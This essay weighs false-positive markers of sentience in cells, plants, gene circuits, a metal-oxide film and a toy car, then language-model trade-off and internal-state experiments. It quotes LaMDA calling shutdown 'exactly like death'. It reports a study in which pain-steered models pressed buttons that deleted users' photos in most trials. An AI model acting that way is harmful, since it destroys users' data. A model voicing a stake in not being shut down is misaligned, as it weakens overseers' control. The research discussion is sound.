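Across all the taxa, Rethink Priorities found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of unknowns and the share of positive features, and took it as a sign that well-studied animals look more sentient. That is probably true to some extent, but the correlation is partly arithmetic, because the positive, negative and unknown shares must add up to 100 per cent and a taxon with many unknowns has less room for positives. The team sensibly advises against converting the scores into probabilities of sentience, because it chose the features partly for convenience and some are much better evidence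 than others.

### How a false positive changes the evidence

The four researchers who produced the table gave their personal views separately. In *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience*, by Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues, Marcus Davis writes that the project's greatest surprise was how widespread conditioned learning was. Nearly every taxon showed it, including single-celled organisms, and so did the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. Davis concluded that many of these behaviours "aren't very impressive" and largely disregarded them when judging which invertebrates are sentient, but accepted that someone could treat their prevalence as weak evidence that sentience is everywhere.

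Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 kinds of animal has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient, and that 90 per cent of sentient organisms show a certain marker. About 200 of the kinds are sentient, and 180 of those show the marker. If 10 per cent of non-sentient organisms also show it, the other 800 kinds include 80 with the marker. Of the 260 kinds with the marker, 180 are sentient, so finding the marker in an animal raises its probability of sentience from 20 to 69 per cent.

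If 60 per cent of non-sentient organisms show the marker, the number of false positives rises to 480. A total of 660 organisms then show the marker, and the probability that any one of them is sentient is 27 per cent.

The absence of a marker can be informative even if the marker has many false positives. In the same example, only 20 of the 200 sentient animals lack the marker, compared with 320 of the 800 non-sentient ones, so an animal without it has about a 6 per cent probability of being sentient. Davis's discovery is a reason to give little weight to a crab's ability to learn a simple association, but if an animal repeatedly failed to learn one in well-designed tests, the case for its sentience would still be much weaker.

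Davis's conclusion depends on being nearly certain that cells and plants feel nothing. Suppose a researcher thinks a marker is equally likely to be good (10 per cent false positives) or poor (60 per cent), and then finds it in a plant. If the researcher had given the plant one chance in 1,000 of being sentient, the probability that the marker is poor rises to 86 per cent, while the plant's chance of being sentient rises only to about one in 400. If the researcher had given the plant an even chance, the probability that the marker is poor rises only to 60 per cent, and the plant's chance of being sentient rises to 72 per cent.

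The strength of a marker as evidence also depends on which non-sentient organisms we count. For a crab, the relevant figure is how often a non-sentient animal with a crab's body and nervous system would show the marker. Nobody knows that figure, because nobody has a list of such animals. Counting every organism equally would make a marker that all bacteria show look worthless, since bacteria vastly outnumber animals, but a biologist studying a crab already knows that it is not a bacterium. Finding that a single cell can learn should raise our estimate of the figure only to the extent that crabs might learn in a similarly simple way.

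Requiring several markers together would help if they failed independently. Three markers might each occur in 90 per cent of sentient and 60 per cent of non-sentient organisms. An organism that showed all three would then go from a 20 per cent probability of sentience to 46 per cent if the markers failed independently, but only to 27 per cent, the same as with one marker, if they always occurred together. There is a real danger that markers give false positives together. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes rats that had lost most of the forebrain but still licked or bit an injury, withdrew the tail less after morphine, and drank more sugar solution when hungry. Cats, rabbits and guinea pigs with similar damage could learn by association. The review comments that a fish could show all the responses it lists and still be no more sentient than a potato. Irvine therefore has good reason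 to ask which criteria matter most, instead of only counting them.

### Weaker or stricter markers

The simplest response is to follow Davis and give the marker less weight. Rethink Priorities considers habituation, sensitisation and classical conditioning poor evidence of sentience. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* goes further and rejects as a marker any response found in any of four kinds of subject: plants and protozoa, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without the main part of the forebrain, and people unaware of a stimulus. This excludes many markers, including avoiding harm, learning a simple association, learning across some gaps between stimuli, and adjusting a reflex to avoid a shock.

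The evidence from people is the most persuasive part of this case because it assumes nothing about plants. People can learn associations while asleep. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in some or all of their field of view, can learn that an image shown there predicts a shock. If humans sometimes learn without awareness, the same learning in a crab cannot establish that the crab is aware, whether or not peas can learn. The review acknowledges a weakness in this evidence, which is that a person who reports nothing may have had a faint experience or forgotten one.

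Rejecting every such marker would be too strict, because a behaviour that unconscious processes sometimes produce can still be evidence of sentience, just as a smoke alarm is evidence of fire even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. The Bayesian calculation requires the rate of false positives, which a few examples do not establish. Rejecting these markers would also considerably weaken the case for some animals. Without associative learning, true crabs would satisfy four criteria instead of five, and the evidence for their sentience would drop from strong to substantial. Without analgesia and flexible self-protection as well, they would satisfy only two.

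Another response keeps the marker but makes it harder to meet. Birch and colleagues did this when they replaced the criteria from 1991, and others have suggested making the learning marker stricter still. Rethink Priorities thinks contextual learning is better evidence than simple conditioning. In one of its examples, cockroaches learned that vanilla meant water and peppermint meant salty water when the light was on, and the reverse in the dark. Neither smell predicts water by itself, so a cockroach that had only come to like vanilla would choose wrongly in the dark.

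*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* proposes testing for the ability to learn entirely new actions, which is harder than adjusting a reflex. Rats that had lost only the cortex, the forebrain's outer layer, could learn to climb onto a platform to escape from a tank of water, but rats without the main part of the forebrain could not. The review also proposes tests of working memory, the ability to hold information briefly and use it. People with blindsight can reach for an object they do not report seeing, but they seem unable to do so if the object disappeared shortly before they reach.

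Researchers could test *Paramecium* for contextual learning by adapting the vibration experiment, pairing the shock with the lower frequency in one culture fluid and the higher frequency in another. Cells that had learned only to avoid one frequency would respond correctly in one fluid and wrongly in the other. Failure would suggest that the stricter test separates cells from insects. But if the cells passed, researchers would have to decide whether to tighten the test again. If they revised it whenever a cell passed, it would soon measure only how different an organism is from a cell.

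Stricter tests also miss more sentient animals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 per cent of sentient organisms and 2 per cent of non-sentient ones pass a difficult test. If an animal has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient before the test, passing raises that to 79 per cent, but failing lowers it only to 15 per cent. Most animals would fail, so we would learn little about most of them. Difficult tests may also detect the wrong thing. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* points out that conscious sight, smell and pain are separable, since people can lose one and keep the others. An animal that passes a visual memory test might therefore see consciously but feel no pain.

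### Requiring a nervous system

A rule that only organisms with neurons can be sentient would remove every false positive in plants and cells. Birch and colleagues come close to this rule when they reject criteria that an organism can meet without a central nervous system. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* explicitly assumes the rule and describes it as the conventional view but not a consensus.

It is hard to say where such a rule should draw the line. Moon jellyfish have neurons but score below protists in the Rethink Priorities table, and the team thinks the jellyfish are unlikely to be sentient. The nematode *C. elegans*, which also has neurons, scores much higher than both, but Daniela Waldhorn's assessment in Waldhorn and colleagues is that it is "probably" not conscious. If having neurons is not enough, supporters of the rule need to say what a nervous system must do. They might answer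 that it must combine many kinds of information quickly and in both directions. But then the rule should require that ability directly, and a plant's lack of neurons would be evidence that it lacks the ability but would not by itself disqualify it.

This weaker version is more defensible. It gives neurons heavy weight without settling the matter by definition, and it would still rank plants and cells lowest on present evidence. Peter Hurford, another member of the Rethink Priorities team, reached a similar position after reading about plants. Hurford came away more impressed by what plants can do, but also more confident that they differ from honeybees and that complicated behaviour can arise without consciousness. A strict rule about neurons would also exclude every robot. Rethink Priorities began scoring robots and AI programs on the same features, but set the attempt aside.

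### Accepting that cells are sentient

The psychologist Arthur Reber and František Baluška accept a conclusion that others try to avoid, that organisms without neurons are sentient. Their theory, the cellular basis of consciousness, holds that sentience began with the first cells and that all living cells have it. On this theory, a *Stentor* that contracts at a tap and a bacterium that swims away from a toxin are both true positives, and human feelings are a later elaboration of the sentience found in the first cells.

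The one real attraction of Reber and Baluška's theory is that it requires no dividing line between animals that feel and animals that don't. Anyone who thinks sentience appeared later in evolution has to explain how creatures that felt nothing gave rise to creatures that felt something, and there is no agreed account of where or how this happened. But Reber and Baluška still need a line between living cells and the chemistry that came before them, and it is no easier to explain why the first cell membrane should have produced a feeling than why the first brain should have.

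Behaviour gives the theory little support, because rival theories predict the same behaviour. A leaky integrator explains why a *Stentor* habituates, and competing effects on contraction may explain why *Physarum* accepts some light to reach food. Adding a feeling to either explanation does not improve its predictions. A supporter can reply that adding feelings to neural explanations of human behaviour does not improve their predictions either, yet people have feelings. But people know this from their own case, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a cell.

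The theory also doesn't establish whether a whole animal is sentient, which is the purpose of markers. A person in a deep coma after a brain injury may feel nothing, although their liver and skin cells are alive and working normally. Whatever those cells might feel, the person does not feel it. Similarly, a crab made of sentient cells might or might not feel pain as a whole animal when it is boiled. To find out, researchers would still need markers for whole animals, and would again have to ask which behaviours the parts can produce on their own.

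Critics mostly regard the theory as too improbable to affect how they weigh evidence. Davis says estimating the chance of sentience in plants, protists or prokaryotes means estimating the chance that "more or less everything I understand about sentience is incorrect", and cannot tell whether that is one in ten thousand or one in a hundred billion. Jason Schukraft, a third member of the team, thinks sentience in these organisms is possible but would mean that the best theories of consciousness are radically mistaken. This is a fair description of how surprising the theory would be, but it is weaker as an argument, because the best theories of consciousness come from studying animals with brains and researchers have not tested them on anything else.

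### Keeping the markers for animals

The remaining option is to keep using markers for crabs and fish but not for plants and cells, as most researchers already do. Like mammals, crabs have neurons, neurotransmitters and a nervous system that brings signals together, so behaviour like a mammal's is more likely to have a similar cause in a crab than in a slime mould.

The restriction does not eliminate false positives, because many of them come from animals. The severed spinal cords belonged to rats and cats. Rethink Priorities also describes earthworms that learned which arm of a T-shaped maze led to a shock, and still avoided that arm after experimenters removed ganglia at the front of the body that are part of the worm's small brain. Cockroaches can also learn with parts of the nervous system outside the brain. If an animal's parts can produce a marker without its brain, the marker is weak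 evidence in that animal, regardless of what slime moulds can do.

Those experiments suggest a way to make the restriction less arbitrary. Researchers can test, for each marker and each kind of animal, whether the behaviour depends on the parts of the nervous system that combine information. The rats in the water tank, for example, needed brain structures to climb onto the platform that a simple reflex does not require. If a crab stopped guarding an injured claw when an anaesthetic silenced its brain but left its reflexes working, guarding would be stronger evidence of sentience in crabs than it is now. If the crab kept guarding the claw, the behaviour would be no better evidence than the same response from a severed spinal cord.

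## Simple artificial systems that pass the same tests

A few researchers believe that every living cell feels, so it is disputed whether cells and plants that show markers of sentience are false positives. Hardly anyone thinks that a strip of metal oxide or a few lines of code can feel, so if one of these shows a marker, the behaviour can presumably occur without feeling.

### Gene circuits that would habituate

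*Engineering Basal Cognition*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Jordi Pla-Mauri and Ricard Solé, describes genetic circuits designed to give bacteria simple kinds of learning. They only simulated the circuits, but they chose well-understood genetic parts.

In the habituation circuit, the stimulus is a small molecule that bacteria use to signal to one another. It enters the cell and binds to a receptor protein, LuxR, which switches on two genes. One makes a fluorescent protein, whose glow is the response. The other makes LacI, a protein that represses the fluorescent gene. The receptor and the fluorescent protein carry a tag that makes the cell break them down quickly. LacI has no tag, and in the simulations it decays 100 times more slowly. Some LacI from each pulse of the stimulus is therefore still present at the next, so the glow weakens.

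LacI works as a leaky integrator. When its level is I, the fluorescent gene runs at 1/(1 + I²) of its full rate. Suppose each pulse adds 0.5 to I, and a tenth of the total decays before the next pulse. At the start of the first four pulses, I is then 0, 0.45, 0.86 and 1.22, so the gene runs at 100, 83, 58 and 40 per cent of its full rate.

This circuit would not pass a full test of habituation. Like the simplest leaky integrator, it should habituate more to stronger signals, because they make more LacI, whereas organisms usually habituate more to weaker ones. The design also has only one stimulus, so it can't show stimulus specificity or dishabituation.

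Sensitisation requires one more protein, TetR, which represses the receptor gene. LacI now represses TetR instead of the fluorescent gene, so each pulse leaves more LacI, less TetR and more receptor, and the next glow is brighter. If LacI represses the fluorescent gene as well, the glow first grows and then shrinks. *Stentor* showed a similar rise and fall in its response to a weak tap paired with a strong one. The circuit produces this pattern with only one type of stimulus, so it does so without associating two stimuli.

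A third circuit responds more to spaced stimuli than to the same amount of stimulation given all at once. Its receptor switches on an activator, AraC, which keeps the fluorescent gene running after the signal has gone. If the AraC level halves every hour and the gene stays on while the level is above 1, a single dose that adds 4 units keeps the gene on for two hours. Two doses of 2 units, an hour apart, keep it on for almost 2.6 hours, because a large dose loses more in its first hour than a small one. The advantage disappears if the gaps are so long that most of the AraC decays before the next dose. Gelber's *Paramecium* also responded for longer after spaced training, but in this circuit slow decay alone produces the spacing effect.

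The circuits may be harder to build than to simulate. They are designed for the bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide about every two hours, and each division dilutes the proteins that hold the memory.

### A metal oxide that responds less each time

Zuo, Panda and colleagues (2017), in *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite*, reported habituation in a thin film of samarium nickelate, a crystal of samarium, nickel and oxygen. They kept the film at 50°C, exposed it to dilute hydrogen for 30 minutes and then to air for 10, and repeated the cycle. Platinum strips on the film split the hydrogen into protons and electrons, which entered the crystal. The electrons became trapped around nickel atoms, and the film conducted less electricity. The conductivity changed less with each new exposure to hydrogen.

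The response shrank because ten minutes of air did not remove all the hydrogen. The film's resistance could rise only to a limit, which it would have reached after several hours in hydrogen. Because some hydrogen remained, each cycle started closer to that limit and the resistance had less room to rise.

The film's declining response is a poor example of habituation by the standard definition, because it comes from a change in the part that detects the stimulus. Zuo and colleagues call the film an "organismoid" and compare it with the slime mould *Physarum* crossing bitter bridges. The comparison is apt. If leftover hydrogen can produce a declining response in a crystal, a declining response in a *Physarum* cell that may have absorbed quinine or salt is weak evidence of learning.

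### Learning an association with one stored number

Pla-Mauri and Solé cite several earlier proposals for gene circuits that would learn by classical conditioning. An electronic device could be even simpler, such as a toy car with a bumper, a light sensor and one stored number, *w*, which starts at 0. The car reverses when it hits something, and also when it detects a light and *w* is above 0.5. Each time the light comes on, the car adjusts *w* by 30 per cent of the way towards 1 if a collision follows, or towards 0 if none does.

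After a collision follows the light once, *w* is 0.3. After a second such pairing it is 0.51, and the car now backs away from the light alone. If collisions happen only at other times, *w* stays at 0, so the car would pass the unpaired control that the tapping experiment on *Stentor* seems to have lacked. If the light comes on once without a collision after those two pairings, *w* drops to 0.36 and the car stops backing away, much as trained *Paramecium* stopped responding to vibration once the shocks ended.

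The car could even show blocking. It would need a sound sensor with its own number, and it would adjust both numbers according to the error in their sum. Once the light fully predicts a collision, almost no error is left, so the number for a sound that accompanies the light barely rises. If collisions damage the car, it links a neutral stimulus with a harmful one, as the learning criterion of Birch and colleagues requires.

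Zuo and colleagues simulated a more elaborate learner, a network with nine excitatory neurons whose connections changed with the relative timing of the neurons' pulses. They trained it on handwritten zeros, then ones, then twos. Under the usual learning rule, new digits became muddled with earlier digits. When the researchers added a gradual decay of old connections, inspired by the nickelate film, the network forgot the zeros to learn the twos but kept the ones. Neuroscientists call this kind of learning associative, although here it linked no signal with harm or reward.

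Rethink Priorities set aside its attempt to score a few robots and AI programs because the ratings required too many subjective judgements and a method designed for invertebrates might not apply to things that are not alive. For example, whether the toy car avoids harm depends on whether a dented bumper harms the car or only its owner.

### The transfer argument

These examples suggest an argument about machines in general:

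1. A few reactions or components can produce the behaviour without any experience.
2. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence of experience when a machine shows it.
3. Tests for sentience in machines must therefore look for something else.

The first premise is secure for declining responses, sensitisation and simple association. Reber and Baluška, who think all cells are sentient, could accept it too, because their theory gives no reason to think that crystals or toy cars are sentient. If someone put the habituation circuit into a real bacterium, Reber and Baluška would say that the bacterium was already sentient and that the added genes made no difference. The premise is less secure for the other markers. A programmer could make a robot guard a damaged arm, but nobody has shown that the flexible guarding Birch and colleagues look for needs only a few components.

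The obvious reply to the second premise is that knowing how one system produces a behaviour does not tell us how another produces it. A calculator and a child can both work out seven times eight, but opening the calculator reveals nothing about how the child does it. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, discuss the principle at issue, "same effect, same cause". Researchers use it to argue from human pain to animal pain, but the argument weakens as the animal's nervous system becomes less like ours or less well understood. The principle is equally weak for arguing from a toy car to a crab or to a far more complicated robot.

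The reply shows that the second premise does not follow from the first alone. If a simple mechanism can produce the behaviour, then the behaviour does not require experience. But how strong the behaviour is as evidence of experience depends on how likely it is that this particular machine produces it by such a mechanism.

Much of the premise still holds, however, for two reasons. Engineers can design machines to produce a particular behaviour, so there is no natural limit on how many non-sentient machines show it. They can also often inspect the mechanism. Anyone who has read the toy car's program learns nothing about its experience by watching it reverse, because they could already predict that from the program. Behaviour is informative only while the mechanism is partly unknown, as it is in large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

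The conclusion is too strong, and it is more defensible to say that a test for a machine should examine both its behaviour and the process that produces it. Researchers can still use behaviour to decide where to look, and examining a system's internal processes can also produce false positives. Keeling and colleagues point out that theories of consciousness can be applied strictly or loosely. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to the sharing of information across the brain. A strict reading excludes every language model, since none has all the features of the human workspace, while some loose readings would count very simple systems as conscious.

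### Neurons, functions and machines

Not all the responses to false positives in cells and plants work for machines. If researchers give a marker less weight, a crab's nervous system and evolutionary relatives still provide evidence that it is sentient, but a machine has little other evidence of sentience. Stricter tests would exclude the nickelate film and perhaps the toy car, but engineers can train a system to pass almost any test they can describe. Researchers could consistently apply the markers only to animals, but they would then have no behavioural test for machines.

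Requiring neurons excludes machines by definition, even a copy of an animal's brain in software. In 2014, researchers made a crude attempt at such a copy by simulating a nematode's nervous system and letting it control a Lego robot. In an essay carried in full by YFile (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch imagine doing the same for an insect or a fish. They argue that if the copy showed the markers that had persuaded us that the original animal was sentient, the change from carbon to silicon would not be a good enough reason to ignore them. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, replies that they have not sufficiently addressed that change of material or the differences between living and non-living things.

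The word "neuron" can also make the requirement too broad, because engineers use it for the units in the digit network, and nobody wants to count those nine units as a nervous system. Defining the requirement by function, such as combining many kinds of information quickly, avoids both problems.

A machine could meet that requirement, but whether it does depends on how precisely one defines the function. Williams (2026) discusses this as the specificity problem in *Do bots feel bad?*. No present machine qualifies if "combining information" means doing it in the same detailed way as a mammal's brain, but the toy car qualifies if it means letting one input change the response to another. Williams suspects that no single level of detail is correct for every purpose. That may be true, but someone deciding whether a machine can suffer has to choose one.

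### Markers by imitation

Language models raise a further problem because they learn from human writing, including descriptions of pain, accounts of what people do to escape it, and discussions of what would convince us that a machine feels. A model may therefore show a marker of sentience simply because people have written about it. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem and stress that it requires no intention to deceive.

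In 2022, Google's LaMDA model told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being switched off would be "exactly like death". From a person, those words would be evidence of fear. But a system trained to continue a conversation as a person might would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. The same problem arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face looks pained when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only has to register the pressure and display the matching expression.

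Cells and plants can't copy behaviour from written descriptions, as language models can. If a pea seedling learned an association, a mechanism in the plant would have to produce the learning. A false positive in a cell shows that a simple mechanism can produce a behaviour, while one in a language model may show only that the behaviour is often described in books. In this respect, a well-controlled plant experiment is easier to interpret than a conversation with a chatbot.

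Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker open to gaming offers no evidence. That is true if imitation would produce the marker as reliably as sentience would. If imitation would produce it less reliably, the marker still offers some evidence.

Andrews and Birch want to replace markers that a system can copy from text with deep features of its architecture, which it cannot copy. They propose finding these features by comparing animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as vertebrates, octopuses and arthropods, to see what they all share. But researchers would first have to identify the sentient animals by their behaviour. According to YFile, Andrews and Birch do not consider this circular, because octopuses and crabs do not learn from human data. This answers the worry about imitation, but not the problem that single cells and severed spinal cords produce some of the same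 markers without imitating anyone.

### Trade-offs in language models

Experimenters have also tested language models for trade-offs. Keeling, Birch and colleagues had nine models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a stated amount of "pain" in one version of the game, and choosing 2 brought "pleasure" in another. Four of the nine models switched away from the highest-scoring option once the pain or pleasure passed some threshold. The wording seems to have mattered as much as the amount. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating".

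In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with outcomes that might matter to a machine, such as deletion, reduced computing power or free time. They tested eight models on six kinds of outcome, with 50 trials at each of 11 levels of severity. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. Models that only repeated a human attitude to pain might well behave erratically when the stakes were unfamiliar, but incoherent choices do not prove that a model feels nothing.

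*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) examined the internal activity of one small model, Gemma-2-9B-it, in the points game. This activity was enough to tell pain from pleasure perfectly, starting in the earliest layers, but a simple count of the words in the prompt also carried much of the same information. Adding a pattern derived from the difference between pain and pleasure shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3. The model therefore has an internal signal that can influence its choice, but the signal could represent the words "pain" and "pleasure" without being anything like pain or pleasure itself.

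Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to remove the influence of words on models' choices. Each model wrote short passages about two "zones" with meaningless names, then processed the finished text again. While it read the passages about one zone, the researchers added a pattern of internal activity associated with good or bad feelings. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible words were the same in every condition, but the choices shifted with the strength of the pattern, and the effect was robust in five of seven models.

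The design resembles tests in which an injured animal comes to prefer the place where it received a painkiller. It rules out the explanation that the model was only reacting to its own cheerful or gloomy sentences. Simple imitation of human writing is also a poor explanation, because the effect was nearly absent in a version of one model trained only to predict text. The effect was still small after the model had learned to follow instructions, and appeared mainly in a later stage of training towards preferred answers.

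However, the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zone. The model seems to have stored something like "this is a bad place" rather than a record of having felt bad there. The researchers also derived the pattern from first-person descriptions of feelings, so the pattern may have activated what the model had learned about such descriptions.

In another test, Berg and Kaiser let one model remove a pattern they had imposed on it. The model removed negative patterns more often than random ones, and strong negative patterns more often than weak ones, but it did not seek out positive ones. This is the closest a language model has come to seeking a painkiller. However, a character in a story who felt dreadful and could make it stop would probably do so, and a model continuing the story would do the same.

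A different test produced behaviour that looks less like seeking relief. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) added a pattern associated with pain to several models and let them press buttons with harmful effects, such as deleting a user's photos. Models that otherwise almost never pressed these buttons did so in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, even when pressing offered them no benefit. When the 32-billion-parameter model could choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. An animal in pain should prefer whatever eases the pain, but Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern mostly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm.

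Williams doubts that present experiments can separate a state that works like pleasure or pain from a preference, a judgement of value or a role. Several studies have found internal states in models that are positive or negative, vary in strength and arise without prompting. Even an electronic thermostat that both heats and cools a room arguably meets these conditions, since its error signal has a direction and a size. Researchers have mostly not tested whether such states motivate a model the way feelings motivate people, who will take a painkiller for a headache even though it doesn't treat the cause.

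Training a model with neutral symbols does not remove the influence of text either. Williams describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues rewarded a small model for reaching one emoji in a maze and penalised it for reaching another. The training linked the two emojis to opposite ends of an internal scale, which also tracked success and failure on unrelated tasks. But pushing the model along this scale had the same effects in copies that had not been trained on the maze, so the scale existed before the training, perhaps because the model had learned it from human writing.

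A cleaner experiment would train a small model on text with every reference to feelings removed, and then with rewards and penalties. If the model later gave up points to end a penalised state, it would probably not be imitating human accounts of pain. The experimenters would still have to show that the model, unlike the toy car, was doing more than adjusting a few stored numbers.
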